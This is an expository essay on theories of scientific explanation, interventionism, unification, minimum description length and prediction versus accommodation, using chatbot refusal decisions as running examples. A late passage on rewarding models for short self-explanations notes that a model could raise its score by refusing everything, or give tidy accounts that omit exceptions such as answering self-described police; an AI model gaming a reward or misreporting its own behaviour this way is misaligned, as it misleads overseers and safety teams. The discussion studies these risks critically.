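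Knowing who is infected also improves a forecast, even though infection doesn't make paresis likely. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have latent untreated syphilis, and 25 of them will develop paresis. A forecaster who knows who is infected can give those 100 people a 25% chance and everyone else no chance, instead of giving every resident a 0.25% chance. The symmetry thesis fails here if "predict" means saying that the event will happen, but the explanation still has predictive value.

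Scriven also argued that evolutionary biology explains which species have evolved without predicting which ones will. Salmon replied that evolutionary theory is probably statistical, and that the 1948 paper had covered only explanations that make an event certain. This reply defends the original thesis but not Hempel's later, broader version. Douglas replies that evolutionary theory does make predictions, such as how similar the genes of two species are and which fossils turn up in rocks of a given age. No one should find human fossils alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. These are real predictions, but they don't show that anyone could have foreseen the evolution of *Tyrannosaurus rex* itself.

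Norwood Russell Hanson raised a harder case when he argued that quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, explains single events that it can't predict. Radioactive decay is an example. An atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within about 5,730 years, and physicists usually take the process to be irreducibly random. If an atom decays this afternoon, nobody could have predicted that it would.

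The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possible reply that quantum mechanics explains the probability of decay but not the individual decay. Explanation and prediction would then still go together, because physicists can derive the probabilities in advance. Salmon, in earlier work, argued instead that setting out everything that affects the chance of an outcome explains the outcome, however unlikely it was. The same facts would then explain why the atom decayed or, if it hadn't, why it survived. Salmon accepted this consequence, though it means that a person could hear a complete explanation and still not know whether the atom had decayed.

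### What would have happened otherwise

Asking what would have changed the outcome makes these cases easier to sort out. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would have changed if the circumstances it cites had been different. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one. Moving a lamp can lengthen the shadow without changing the pole's height, so the shadow's length doesn't explain the height.

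Philosophers call this the interventionist account, because it concerns changes of a special kind. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether *X* explains *Y*. An intervention is something that changes *X* and meets three main conditions:

- The change in *X* is due entirely to the intervention.
- The intervention affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
- The intervention is not correlated with other causes of *Y*.

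Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger is an intervention on the needle. Lowering the air pressure across the whole region would also move the needle, but it could affect the storm by a route other than the needle, so it wouldn't count as an intervention. Natural processes can also be interventions if they meet the conditions, so the account can cover events that no human could bring about.

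In an invented example, a coastal town has storms on half of all days. A resident predicts a storm when the barometer needle falls and a calm day when it doesn't. After 100 days, a neighbour starts tossing a coin each morning, pushing the needle down for heads and holding it up for tails. The table gives the results for the first 100 days and the expected results for the next 100.

| Needle | Storm | No storm |
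|---|---|---|
| Falls by itself | 45 days | 5 days |
| Stays up by itself | 5 days | 45 days |
| Neighbour pushes it down | 25 days | 25 days |
| Neighbour holds it up | 25 days | 25 days |

The resident's rule is right on 90 of the first 100 days. Over the next 100 it is right on only about 50, so the resident would do as well by predicting a storm every day. The weather and the rule are the same as before, but the neighbour has broken the connection between the needle and the air pressure, which was the only reason the rule worked.

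### Predicting what happens and predicting the result of a change

The resident began with observational predictions, which say what someone will find if nobody interferes. An interventional prediction says what will happen if someone changes something. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two by writing "do" for a change that someone makes:

P(storm | needle low) = 0.9, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.5.

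More observation doesn't always reveal the second number. Woodward's chapter *Explanation* (2002) compares two possible systems. In one, air pressure moves the barometer needle and causes the storm. In the other, the needle controls the air pressure, which then causes the storm. In both systems, someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the needle. So the two can produce the same statistical pattern, no matter how many days people record. But in the second system, someone could bring on a storm by pushing the needle down.

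People make this mistake with real causes as well. Douglas repeats the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of air force pilots who seemed to do worse after praise and better after criticism. The better explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary performances to follow unusually good or bad ones. An instructor could have used praise to predict a worse flight next time, but if praise had no effect, he would have seen the same decline after he stopped praising good flights.

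The same caution applies to the business-plan example. Suppose a chatbot's past conversations showed that it usually approved of plans whose authors said they were proud of them. Those authors might have written better plans. In that case, the remark would help predict the chatbot's verdict even if it had no effect on it. Deleting the remark and leaving the rest of the request unchanged, as in the original example, avoids this problem.

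Woodward's account also shows why syphilis is relevant to paresis even though it doesn't make paresis likely. Treating the infection with penicillin in time would reduce the patient's chance of paresis from about 25% to zero. Woodward's 1997 article deals only with general patterns and averages, so strictly it explains why paresis occurs among people with untreated syphilis. Woodward thought the account could extend to individual cases but left that for later work.

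On this account, explanations don't need strict laws. A gardener might have an equation for how much taller a plant grows with more water and fertiliser. The equation can explain the plant's height if it still holds when the gardener changes those amounts, even though it would fail if someone heated the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward calls this kind of stability "invariance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* compares Hooke's law, which relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched, with Newton's law of gravity. Hooke's law fails once the spring stretches too far, while the law of gravity holds over a much wider range of changes and so can be used to answer more what-if questions.

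Critics point out that the definition of an intervention already uses the idea of a cause. Woodward accepts that the account can't reduce causation to something simpler, but denies that this makes it useless for finding causes. The neighbour can run the test without already knowing whether needles cause storms. They only need to know how the coin toss moves the needle, and that the toss is unrelated to the other causes of storms.

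Another criticism is that the account favours endless detail. A description of every molecule in a gas would seem to count as a better explanation than the gas's temperature and pressure, because it would answer more what-if questions, even though hardly anyone could use it.

### Explanations as tools for prediction

Salmon once imagined a being that knew every fact and could predict everything, and thought that it would still want explanations. He later wrote that such a being would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas agrees that explanations might be of little use to it, but argues that people need them because they can't cope with that much detail. Explanations organise the world enough for people to work out what to expect.

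Douglas therefore proposes that an explanation is a tool for thinking of new predictions, which people can then use to test the explanation. The better an explanation is at generating testable predictions, the stronger it is as a scientific explanation.

An example from Hempel's 1965 essay illustrates the idea. Pumps in the seventeenth century could not raise water more than about 34 feet, and Galileo's student Torricelli explained this by the weight of the air. Air presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe until the weight of the water balances the pressure. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury only about 2.4 feet (34/14) high. Torricelli confirmed this by experiment. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it. A few years later, Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer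 up the Puy de Dôme in France and found that the column was shorter there.

By contrast, Rudyard Kipling's children's story about how the leopard got its spots names a cause but gives readers no clear idea what else to expect. Vague explanations have the same weakness. Someone who attributes global warming to "something changing in the planet's conditions" is almost certainly right but gives scientists little to test. An explanation citing greenhouse gases is riskier and much more useful. In the business-plan example, "I weigh strengths against weaknesses" would do badly by Douglas's standard for the same reason.

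Douglas keeps the practical link between explanation and prediction that Hempel and Oppenheim valued in 1948. They wrote that "potential predictive force" gives scientific explanation its importance, though Hempel left out that paragraph when he reprinted the paper in 1965. But Douglas drops the idea that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. A scientist may derive a prediction from an explanation by analogy, or by thinking through how a mechanism would work in a new setting. The explanation also doesn't have to predict the event it explains. Evolutionary biologists can explain the rise of a species they could never have predicted, provided that they can use the explanation to work out what else to look for.

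Some true explanations may offer little to test. A witness might correctly say that a driver swerved to avoid a cat, when the cat has gone and nobody else saw it. Douglas allows for one-time events, such as the big bang, if they have other consequences that people can check. The witness's account might have none, but that wouldn't make it false. A false theory can also generate many predictions, so Douglas treats the ability to generate them as a reason to test an explanation and looks at the results before trusting it. Douglas also thinks that successful predictions support a theory more than the facts it was built to fit do, but this is a separate and disputed claim.

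The barometer is a more serious problem. The resident's rule generates a new, testable prediction every morning, and 90% of them come true. If the grade depended only on the number of successful predictions, "the needle fell" would be an excellent explanation of a storm. Douglas calls a falling barometer a "lousy explanation" of the weather and prefers low pressure, which scientists can develop into a fuller causal account by adding temperature and moisture. But the proposal includes no way to weigh one kind of prediction against another. Woodward's distinction suggests giving extra weight to predictions about what happens after someone makes a change. The needle explanation would then score badly, because anyone who thought the needle caused storms would wrongly expect the neighbour to cause one by moving it with a finger.

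## Unification: explaining much with little

The needle rule was right on nine days out of ten, but it covered only the storms in one town. Air pressure helps explain storms, and it also explains how far a pump can lift water and why a column of mercury is shorter on a mountain. Air pressure does better on the test of unification because one principle covers many different facts.

### Newton, Kepler and Galileo

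A standard example is Isaac Newton's derivation of two older laws. Johannes Kepler had found that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Galileo had found that a dropped stone falls a distance proportional to the square of the time it has been falling. The two laws seem unrelated.

In Newton's theory, a body of mass *M* gives anything at a distance *r* an acceleration towards it of *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the same number everywhere. Near the ground *r* barely changes, so a stone falls with a constant acceleration *g* and covers ½*gt*² in time *t*. This is Galileo's law. A planet that circles the sun once in time *T* must accelerate towards the sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting this equal to *GM*/*r*² gives

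*T*²/*r*³ = 4π²/(*GM*),

which is the same for every planet because they all circle the same sun. This is Kepler's law for circular orbits. Ellipses take more work.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, took this kind of reduction to be the essence of scientific explanation. Science helps people understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts they must accept without explanation. Friedman's main example was the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. If it had explained only how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related, it would have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same mechanics also explains how fast gases diffuse, how much heat it takes to warm them, and Kepler's and Galileo's laws.

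Friedman wanted a standard that didn't depend on what people find natural. People are familiar with their refrigerators without understanding how they work, and physicists explain familiar things, such as reflected light, in terms of electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar.

### The trouble with counting laws

Anyone can join Kepler's law and Galileo's law with "and" and call the result one law. To prevent this, Friedman asked whether the parts of a law are acceptable independently of the whole, meaning that some evidence is enough to accept the part but not the whole. Observations of the planets are enough to accept Kepler's law but not the combined sentence, and the same is true of observations of dropped stones and Galileo's law. The combined sentence therefore counts as two laws and explains neither.

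Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's definition rules out too much. *Explanation = unification?* (Roche and Sober, 2017) goes through his example. The gas law and the first law of thermodynamics, which concerns the conservation of energy, together explain how a gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat. Each law has its own evidence, so by Friedman's definition the pair can't explain anything.

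Roche and Sober accept the objection but show that a small change can answer it. On their revised account, a pair of laws can explain a result only if the derivation uses both laws. Deriving the expansion of the gas requires both, so the pair can explain it. Deriving Kepler's law from "Kepler's law and Galileo's law" doesn't use Galileo's law, so the pair still can't explain its own parts.

Roche and Sober then raise their own objection, which is harder to answer. Suppose two scientists, Ann and Ben, accept a deep law that implies two narrower ones. Ann has separate evidence for each narrower law, while Ben believes them only because they follow from the deep law. By Friedman's definition, the deep law explains the narrower laws for Ann but not for Ben. Roche and Sober think evidence can affect whether someone is justified in believing that one law explains another, but not whether it does.

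Counting any evidence that someone could have doesn't help. "All ravens are black" would then split into a law about male ravens and a law about female ravens, since someone could have evidence for one and not the other. Every other law would split similarly, and no law would explain anything.

### Few patterns, many conclusions

Kitcher kept Friedman's aim but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) introduced the idea, and *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher, 1989) developed it. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. A physicist using Newton's pattern might name a body, list the forces on it, apply the laws of motion and derive its path. The physicist can fill the blanks with Mars and the sun, or with a stone and the earth.

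A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, if it contains fewer patterns, and if the patterns are more stringent, meaning that they put tighter limits on what can go in the blanks. The stringency criterion excludes arguments that would work for anything. For example, "It happened because it happened" yields every true conclusion from a single pattern but places no limits on what it explains. Explanation B of the business-plan verdict, about weighing strengths against weaknesses, placed almost no limits either.

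Kitcher also requires people to use their patterns consistently. Someone who accepts a derivation of the path of Mars can't refuse the same kind of derivation for Venus.

Kitcher used this account to answer the flagpole problem. An object's origin and later history can account for its size whether or not it casts a shadow. Deriving sizes from shadows would therefore require an extra pattern without yielding any new conclusions.

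### Cases that unification gets wrong

In *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, Barnes (1992) argued that Kitcher's theory can't account for the direction of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the solar system. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' positions a century from now from their present positions, or the reverse. The backward derivations are as numerous as the forward ones and use the same laws, so they unify equally well. But people don't usually think that Mars is where it is tonight because of where it will be in a century. A defender could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, but this reply gives up the ordinary judgements about cause and effect that Kitcher had hoped to recover.

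*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) describes a town destroyed by a tornado. The only surviving record lists the residents, their clubs and whether each resident was bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. If the club was large enough, "all Rotary members are bald" covers many entries with one principle, so it unifies what we know about the town. But it doesn't explain why John, a member, was bald. We can see this by asking what would have happened if he had left the club. His hair would not have grown back.

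Good explanations can also make knowledge less unified. Max Planck explained the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies by introducing quanta, or small packets of energy. According to Gijsbers, this explanation undid many of the connections physicists had drawn by treating light as a wave, and hardly anyone, not even Planck, was willing to believe it. Roche and Sober give a simpler example, a red rose and a red fire hydrant. Their shared colour is a coincidence, so the right explanation gives each object's colour its own cause.

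Gijsbers concludes that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. People prefer unifying explanations because the premises fit what they already believe and so are easier to accept. Roche and Sober also suspect that philosophers have confused a reason to believe a hypothesis with what makes it explanatory. They acknowledge that unifying hypotheses sometimes predict more accurately.

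*Scientific explanation and understanding* (Bangu, 2016) defends a revised version of unificationism. Bangu agrees that Friedman and Kitcher showed how people come to understand the world as a whole but neglected how they understand any one thing in it. Deriving a law from a wider theory can also help people understand a single thing. In Kepler's law, *T*²/*r*³ is only known to be the same for all the planets. Newton's version gives the value, 4π²/(*GM*), which shows that it depends on the mass of the sun.

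The moon's orbit shows the gain. A stone falling near the earth's surface accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre, so by the inverse-square law its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller. With that acceleration it should circle the earth in about 27 days, which it does.

Bangu proposes making the causal account of explanation part of a unificationist account. That could exclude the Rotary rule, but only because club membership doesn't cause baldness, not because the rule fails to unify.

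Some questions may still require unification. *Unification, the answer to resemblance questions* (Weber and Lefevere, 2017) argues that scientists sometimes ask why things resemble each other, and that they can't answer properly without unification. A user might ask the same kind of question about a chatbot that refused two seemingly unrelated requests. One principle could explain both refusals, or each could have a separate cause.

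### Putting a price on rules

Kitcher did not say how many extra conclusions would justify an extra pattern. Gijsbers describes a theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert in which each new hypothesis counts against unification and each observation it takes in counts towards it. A hypothesis that explains only one observation reduces unification overall. But Schurz and Lambert don't say exactly how much each hypothesis or observation counts.

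A principle from statistics and computer science called minimum description length does set prices, in bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the basic version. The best hypothesis *H* for some data *D* is the one with the lowest total

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to describe the data with its help.

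*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the same inputs, but only Alice knows their labels. To save bits, she can send Bob a rule and whatever else he needs to get the labels right.

Suppose the inputs are 1,000 requests to a chatbot, which refused about half of them. Without a rule, Alice sends Bob one bit per decision, or 1,000 bits in all. If they share a list of 32,768 words, each word takes 15 bits. The rule "Refuse questions about weapons" takes 60 bits and has 30 exceptions. "Refuse questions about weapons unless they concern history or fiction" takes 150 bits and has 5 exceptions.

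Alice also has to tell Bob about the exceptions. Their number could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so sending it takes about 10 bits. Identifying which *k* requests are exceptions takes log₂ C(1000, *k*) bits, where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 1,000. The identification takes 191 bits for 30 exceptions and 43 bits for 5.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the decisions | Total |
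|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Weigh benefits against harms" | 60 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| "Refuse questions about weapons" | 60 | 201 | 261 |
| "Refuse questions about weapons unless they concern history or fiction" | 150 | 53 | 203 |

The longer weapons rule takes 90 more bits to state than the shorter one but needs 148 fewer bits for its exceptions. With less data, the shorter rule would have the lower total. For 200 requests, with 6 exceptions to the shorter rule and 1 to the longer, the totals would be 104 bits for the shorter rule and 165 for the longer. Counting the length of the rule makes it harder for a detailed rule to score better by fitting the quirks of a small sample.

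The rule "weigh benefits against harms" does worse than no rule at all. It may be compatible with every decision, but if Bob can't use it to work out which requests the chatbot refused, Alice has to send all 1,000 decisions as well as the rule.

Scored this way, unification becomes partly a test of prediction, which is even clearer when a rule gives probabilities. Encoding a decision to which the rule gave probability *p* then takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) writes the total in this form and notes that a longer description is worthwhile only if it saves at least as many bits on the data as it adds.

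A short rule that fits is also less likely to be a fluke. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) bases this on the fact that at most 2^*k* rules have a description of *k* bits or fewer, which is 1,024 rules for ten bits. If a chatbot made 20 decisions by tossing a coin, the chance that any of those 1,024 rules would match all 20 is at most about one in a thousand.

However, description length doesn't show whether a rule identifies a cause. The Rotary rule saves bits like any other. If the weapons questions in Alice's sample were the only requests that ended in a question mark, a rule about question marks would do as well as the rule about weapons. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to remove the question marks, run the requests again and add the results to the data.

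### Breadth and brevity as a training signal

A developer could reward a model for self-explanations that save bits. The model would describe how it handles some class of requests, and a simulator (a person or another model) would predict the model's decisions with and without the description. The reward would be the number of bits the description saved, minus the description's length in bits.

This would counter some habits that approval encourages. Listing six reasons when only one had an effect would add bits and lower the score, and so would flattering the user. The score would also enforce Kitcher's demand for consistency. If a model's explanation were that it refuses questions about weapons, it would lose points for every such question it answered.

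A cruder score, such as a count of the decisions that fit the stated principle, would be easy to game, because "I try to be helpful and avoid harm" would score very well. Banning empty principles one by one may not work either, as Kitcher's theory shows. Kitcher noticed that if someone replaced every good pattern with one that derives the same conclusions from themselves, the two sets would score equally well under the theory. So Kitcher excluded any pattern that could yield every sentence if the limits on its blanks were removed. Gijsbers found an equally empty pattern that this rule allows, "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon", which can only yield sentences saying that something is bigger than the moon. A chatbot's version might be "I refused because this is the kind of weapons question I refuse".

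Properly counting bits deals with empty principles, but the number of bits a rule takes still depends on what information the simulator already has. "Refuse category four requests" takes only 60 bits. A simulator that had seen the company's policy could use this rule to make excellent predictions, while an ordinary user would learn almost nothing from it.

The model could also raise its score by changing its behaviour. The rule "Refuse everything" takes 30 bits to state and has no exceptions if the model does refuse everything.

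Neat but false explanations are harder to prevent. The philosopher David Lewis asked what happens to unificationism if the world isn't unified. Kitcher pictures an "obsessive unifier" who derives everything from a tidy system when the real causes are varied. His answer is that the only causes are those that science would identify in the long run as it searched for order. Whatever its merits in physics, this answer helps little with a chatbot's tidy account of itself, because that account didn't come from a long scientific search and a researcher can show that it is wrong by changing a request.

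Suppose three of the five exceptions to the longer weapons rule were questions from people who said they were police officers, and the chatbot answered them for that reason. Adding "or police ask" to the rule would take 45 bits but save only 24. The explanation with the best score would leave out the police exception, although a safety team might want to know about it more than anything else in the rule. With ten times as many requests and the same proportions, the three words would save about 245 bits and be worth including. But a model might have hundreds of local rules that each apply even more rarely, and a score for brevity would favour an explanation that mentioned none of them.

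A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that rewards a model for short or general explanations of its own behaviour. The closest training example is *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), which trains a model to explain its observations, rather than itself, by building programs that reconstruct them. The method multiplies the reconstruction error by a penalty factor once for each step in the program, and trains the model on the program length with the lowest result. If the factor were 1.1, an extra step would have to reduce the error by more than 9% to be worth adding.

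Other researchers have used description length to evaluate explanations without training on it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) apply it to highlight explanations, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most. They test whether the highest importance scores help predict the model's answers. One way to measure description length is to predict the answers in order, learning from each one, and add up how surprising each was, in bits. Highlights are not self-explanations, though, because they don't give reasons in ordinary language.

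In 2024, the Alignment Research Center introduced a related measure for mathematical explanations of what happens inside a neural network, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. According to Shallow Review's overview of this research, *Heuristic explanations*, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as someone could by running the network on a sample of inputs.

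## Predicting beforehand and fitting afterwards

Alice wrote her rule about the chatbot's refusals after seeing all 1,000 decisions. Counting the rule's length made it harder for her to fit chance patterns in that sample. A more familiar precaution is to check the rule against decisions she hadn't seen when she wrote it. Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for fitting a theory to facts already known. Since the nineteenth century, they have argued about whether a fact supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory was fitted to it.

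### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The dispute began with theories about things nobody could observe. Critics complained that scientists could always adjust such theories to fit the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell replied that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists gave them so much weight.

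Whewell's conclusion was too strong, because philosophers credit several false theories, including Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, with successful new predictions. But Mill still had to explain why such predictions impressed so many scientists.

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for proposing it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible. If the theory was only a guess, he thought, proposing it first adds nothing to its credibility.

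The philosopher Colin Howson later developed this argument. Invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose two theories about a new material each have a 10% chance of being right. The rigid theory implies that the material melts at 300 degrees. The flexible theory allows 20 equally likely melting points, from 110 to 300 degrees in steps of ten. A test gives 300, so supporters of the flexible theory adopt the version with that number, and both theories now fit the result. But that version started with only a twentieth of the flexible theory's 10% chance, or 0.5%, so the rigid theory is now 20 times as probable. The ratio would be the same if people had written down both theories after the test.

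### Popper on theories that explain everything

Karl Popper worried about theories flexible enough to fit any result. As a young man he noticed that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could explain whatever happened. In a lecture he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, meaning that he had turned his drives to a good end. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

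Popper contrasted these theories with Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers could have measured a different angle during the eclipse of 1919, which would have counted against the theory. Popper thought this risk was what made a theory scientific. When relativity passed the test, he thought scientists could accept it tentatively until it failed a later one, but he didn't think passing made it probable.

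Popper's complaint applies whether a theory came before or after the events it explains. If the theory fits the drowning and the rescue equally well, neither event supports it over its rivals. A reader can check for this problem by asking what the theory rules out.

### Unknown facts and unused facts

Popper counted a prediction as novel only if scientists did not know the predicted fact, or expected the opposite, when they constructed the theory. Philosophers call this temporal novelty. Oddly, it makes the strength of the evidence depend on whether the fact or the theory came first. Astronomers had known for decades before Einstein's theory that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies, yet many people count the fact that Einstein's theory gives the right rate among its best evidence.

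Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. Mercury's orbit is use-novel evidence for general relativity if Einstein built the theory without it, though historians disagree about whether he did. Their disagreement shows a weakness of the definition, since the support for a theory then depends on what its author was thinking, which others can rarely check.

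Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, separates three views about why novelty might matter:

- Naive predictivism: only predicted facts support a theory.
- Strong predictivism: fitted facts give some support, but prediction is better in itself.
- Weak predictivism: prediction is a sign of something else that is good about the theory, such as a reliable method behind it.

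Weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction matters only as a sign of some other quality, has the most defenders. On this view, someone who could examine that quality directly would usually not need to know whether the theory or the evidence came first.

### Howson's urn

The usual argument for naive predictivism is that if a scientist builds a theory to fit certain facts, those facts never had a chance to refute it. Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, gave a counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times. They then propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion they drew.

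If 620 of 1,000 draws are black, standard statistical methods estimate that about 59% to 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, yet the draws support it very well. Howson notes that this depends on the background theory that each draw has the same chance of being black. If someone had been secretly changing the tickets, the estimate could be badly wrong.

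Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found the mistake in the argument that Howson was attacking. Suppose a teacher averages a class's exam scores and announces the result. The announced average will fit the scores whatever they are, but a false average would not fit them. The argument for naive predictivism establishes only that a hypothesis constructed from the data will fit whatever the data are, when it needs to establish that the hypothesis would fit even if it were false.

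Dellsén adds that, under naive predictivism, a theory could lose all its support when a scientist improves it in light of new evidence. If a theory had predicted a hundred results and its author then adjusted it to fit one more, the improved theory would have no support, because its author had designed it to fit all 101.

### Maher's coins

The best-known argument for weak predictivism is a coin example from Maher's (1988) *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. Maher imagines an apparently normal coin and two people. The first person writes down a random-looking list of 100 results in advance, and the first 99 tosses match it. The second watches 99 tosses, then lists the results and adds a guess about the next. Both say toss 100 will be heads. People Maher asked were nearly certain the first person would be right, but gave the second about a 50% chance.

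To put numbers on this, suppose that one person in a million has a method that always works and that everyone else is guessing. Let *p* be this starting probability. A guesser calls *n* tosses correctly with probability 1/2^*n*, so after *n* correct calls,

P(reliable method) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2^*n*).

If the coin is fair, the chance that the next call is right is this probability plus half of what remains.

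| Correct calls in advance | Chance of a reliable method | Chance that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

After 99 correct calls, the chance that the predictor was only guessing is less than two in a trillion trillion. The reciter's record gives no such evidence of skill, since anyone can read out results they have already seen. The predictor's call for toss 100 therefore deserves almost complete belief, while the reciter's is hardly more credible than a random guess.

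The row for 20 calls shows how much the starting probability matters. If a million people each called 20 tosses, about one would get them all right by using the method and about one by luck. An observer who met one of these two would have a roughly even chance of having met the lucky one.

Maher's real example is the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 published a table of 62 known elements and used gaps in it to describe three that nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical until they discovered two of the three, gallium and scandium, and then became much more confident about the third. Two more elements added very little data to the original 62, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions persuaded chemists that Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns worked. Historians and philosophers still dispute whether chemists were more impressed by the predictions or by how neatly the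 table arranged the elements they already knew.

Maher also proves that the advantage depends on certain assumptions. For instance, the observer must be unsure whether the method is reliable. If the observer knew that both people were guessing, the predictor's 99 successes would be a fluke, and the predictor's chance of being right about toss 100 would still be one half.

### Lange's and Worrall's replies

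In 2001, Marc Lange changed one detail of the story. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people say the pattern will continue. Now there is little reason to trust the predictor more than the reciter. Lange concludes that the original difference in trust did not come from prediction as such. A random-looking list seems to be 100 unconnected claims, so getting 99 right gives no reason to believe the last. The predictor's success suggests that something connects the claims after all. When the tosses alternate, anyone can see a connection, including the reciter.

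John Worrall asks instead how scientists used the evidence. Theories often have a central idea and some free parameters, which scientists fill in from data. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't give the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can work it out by shining the light through two slits and measuring the bright and dark bands. In Worrall's view, those bands support that wavelength only if there is independent reason to accept the wave theory, and they give the wave theory itself no support. If physicists then use the wavelength to predict the pattern from a single slit, a correct prediction supports both the theory and the wavelength.

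In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that whether the theory or the evidence came first never matters in itself to science, and that Maher's account is a less well-formulated version of his own. He also rejects Lange's diagnosis. On Worrall's account, the reciter in the coin example would be someone who filled in 99 blanks with 99 results and had none left to test whether there was a method.

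Worrall's version is easier to apply than use-novelty because it depends on whether the fact was needed to build the theory. An outsider can often determine that by examining the theory, without knowing what its author was thinking.

### Overfitting

Filling in blanks from data is also risky because data contain errors. In an invented example, someone measures the depth of the water in a bath that is filling by exactly one centimetre a minute. Ripples put each reading off by a few millimetres, so the readings after one, two, three and four minutes are 1.3, 1.8, 3.4 and 3.7 centimetres.

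The best straight line misses these readings by up to 0.4 centimetres. A cubic curve, which has two more adjustable numbers, passes through all four exactly. But the line predicts a depth of 4.75 centimetres after five minutes, close to the true 5, whereas the curve predicts 0.3. The curve's prediction is worse because it fits the errors caused by ripples as well as the trend in the water's depth, which statisticians call overfitting.

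In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober used the problem of overfitting to defend prediction. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. Someone who knows nothing else about the theories has a reason to prefer Penny's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the data she hadn't seen.

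That reason disappears if the theories are open to inspection. Statisticians can then estimate how accurately a model will predict new data by using the Akaike information criterion, which in the form Hitchcock and Sober use is

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. If the bath readings are typically off by 0.3 centimetres, the curve's perfect fit raises its score by about 1.7 compared with the line. Its two extra parameters cost 2, so the line wins. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that once such a score is available, it no longer matters who predicted what. Annie may even do better, because she used more data.

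The criterion's assumptions may not hold, so researchers often test the model on held-out data, which they set aside before fitting it. In cross-validation, they divide the data into several parts, fit the model to all but one, and see how well it predicts the part they left out. They repeat this until they have left out each part once, so they use every observation for both fitting and testing.

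### How much the order matters in practice

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that scientists gain little by preferring predicted facts to fitted ones. Stories like Maher's are persuasive because the reader can't see the theory or the reasons for it, whereas scientists usually publish both. Suppose one geologist works out from established theory that a certain event makes earthquakes more likely, and then finds that worldwide records agree. Another notices the pattern in the records first, and then finds the same theoretical support. Both end up with the same simple theory and the same evidence, so there seems to be little reason to trust one geologist more than the other.

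More data can also substitute for prediction. If one researcher fits a model to 200 observations and predicts another 200, while a second fits a similar model to all 400 and cross-validates it, Syrjänen sees no compelling reason to prefer the first model.

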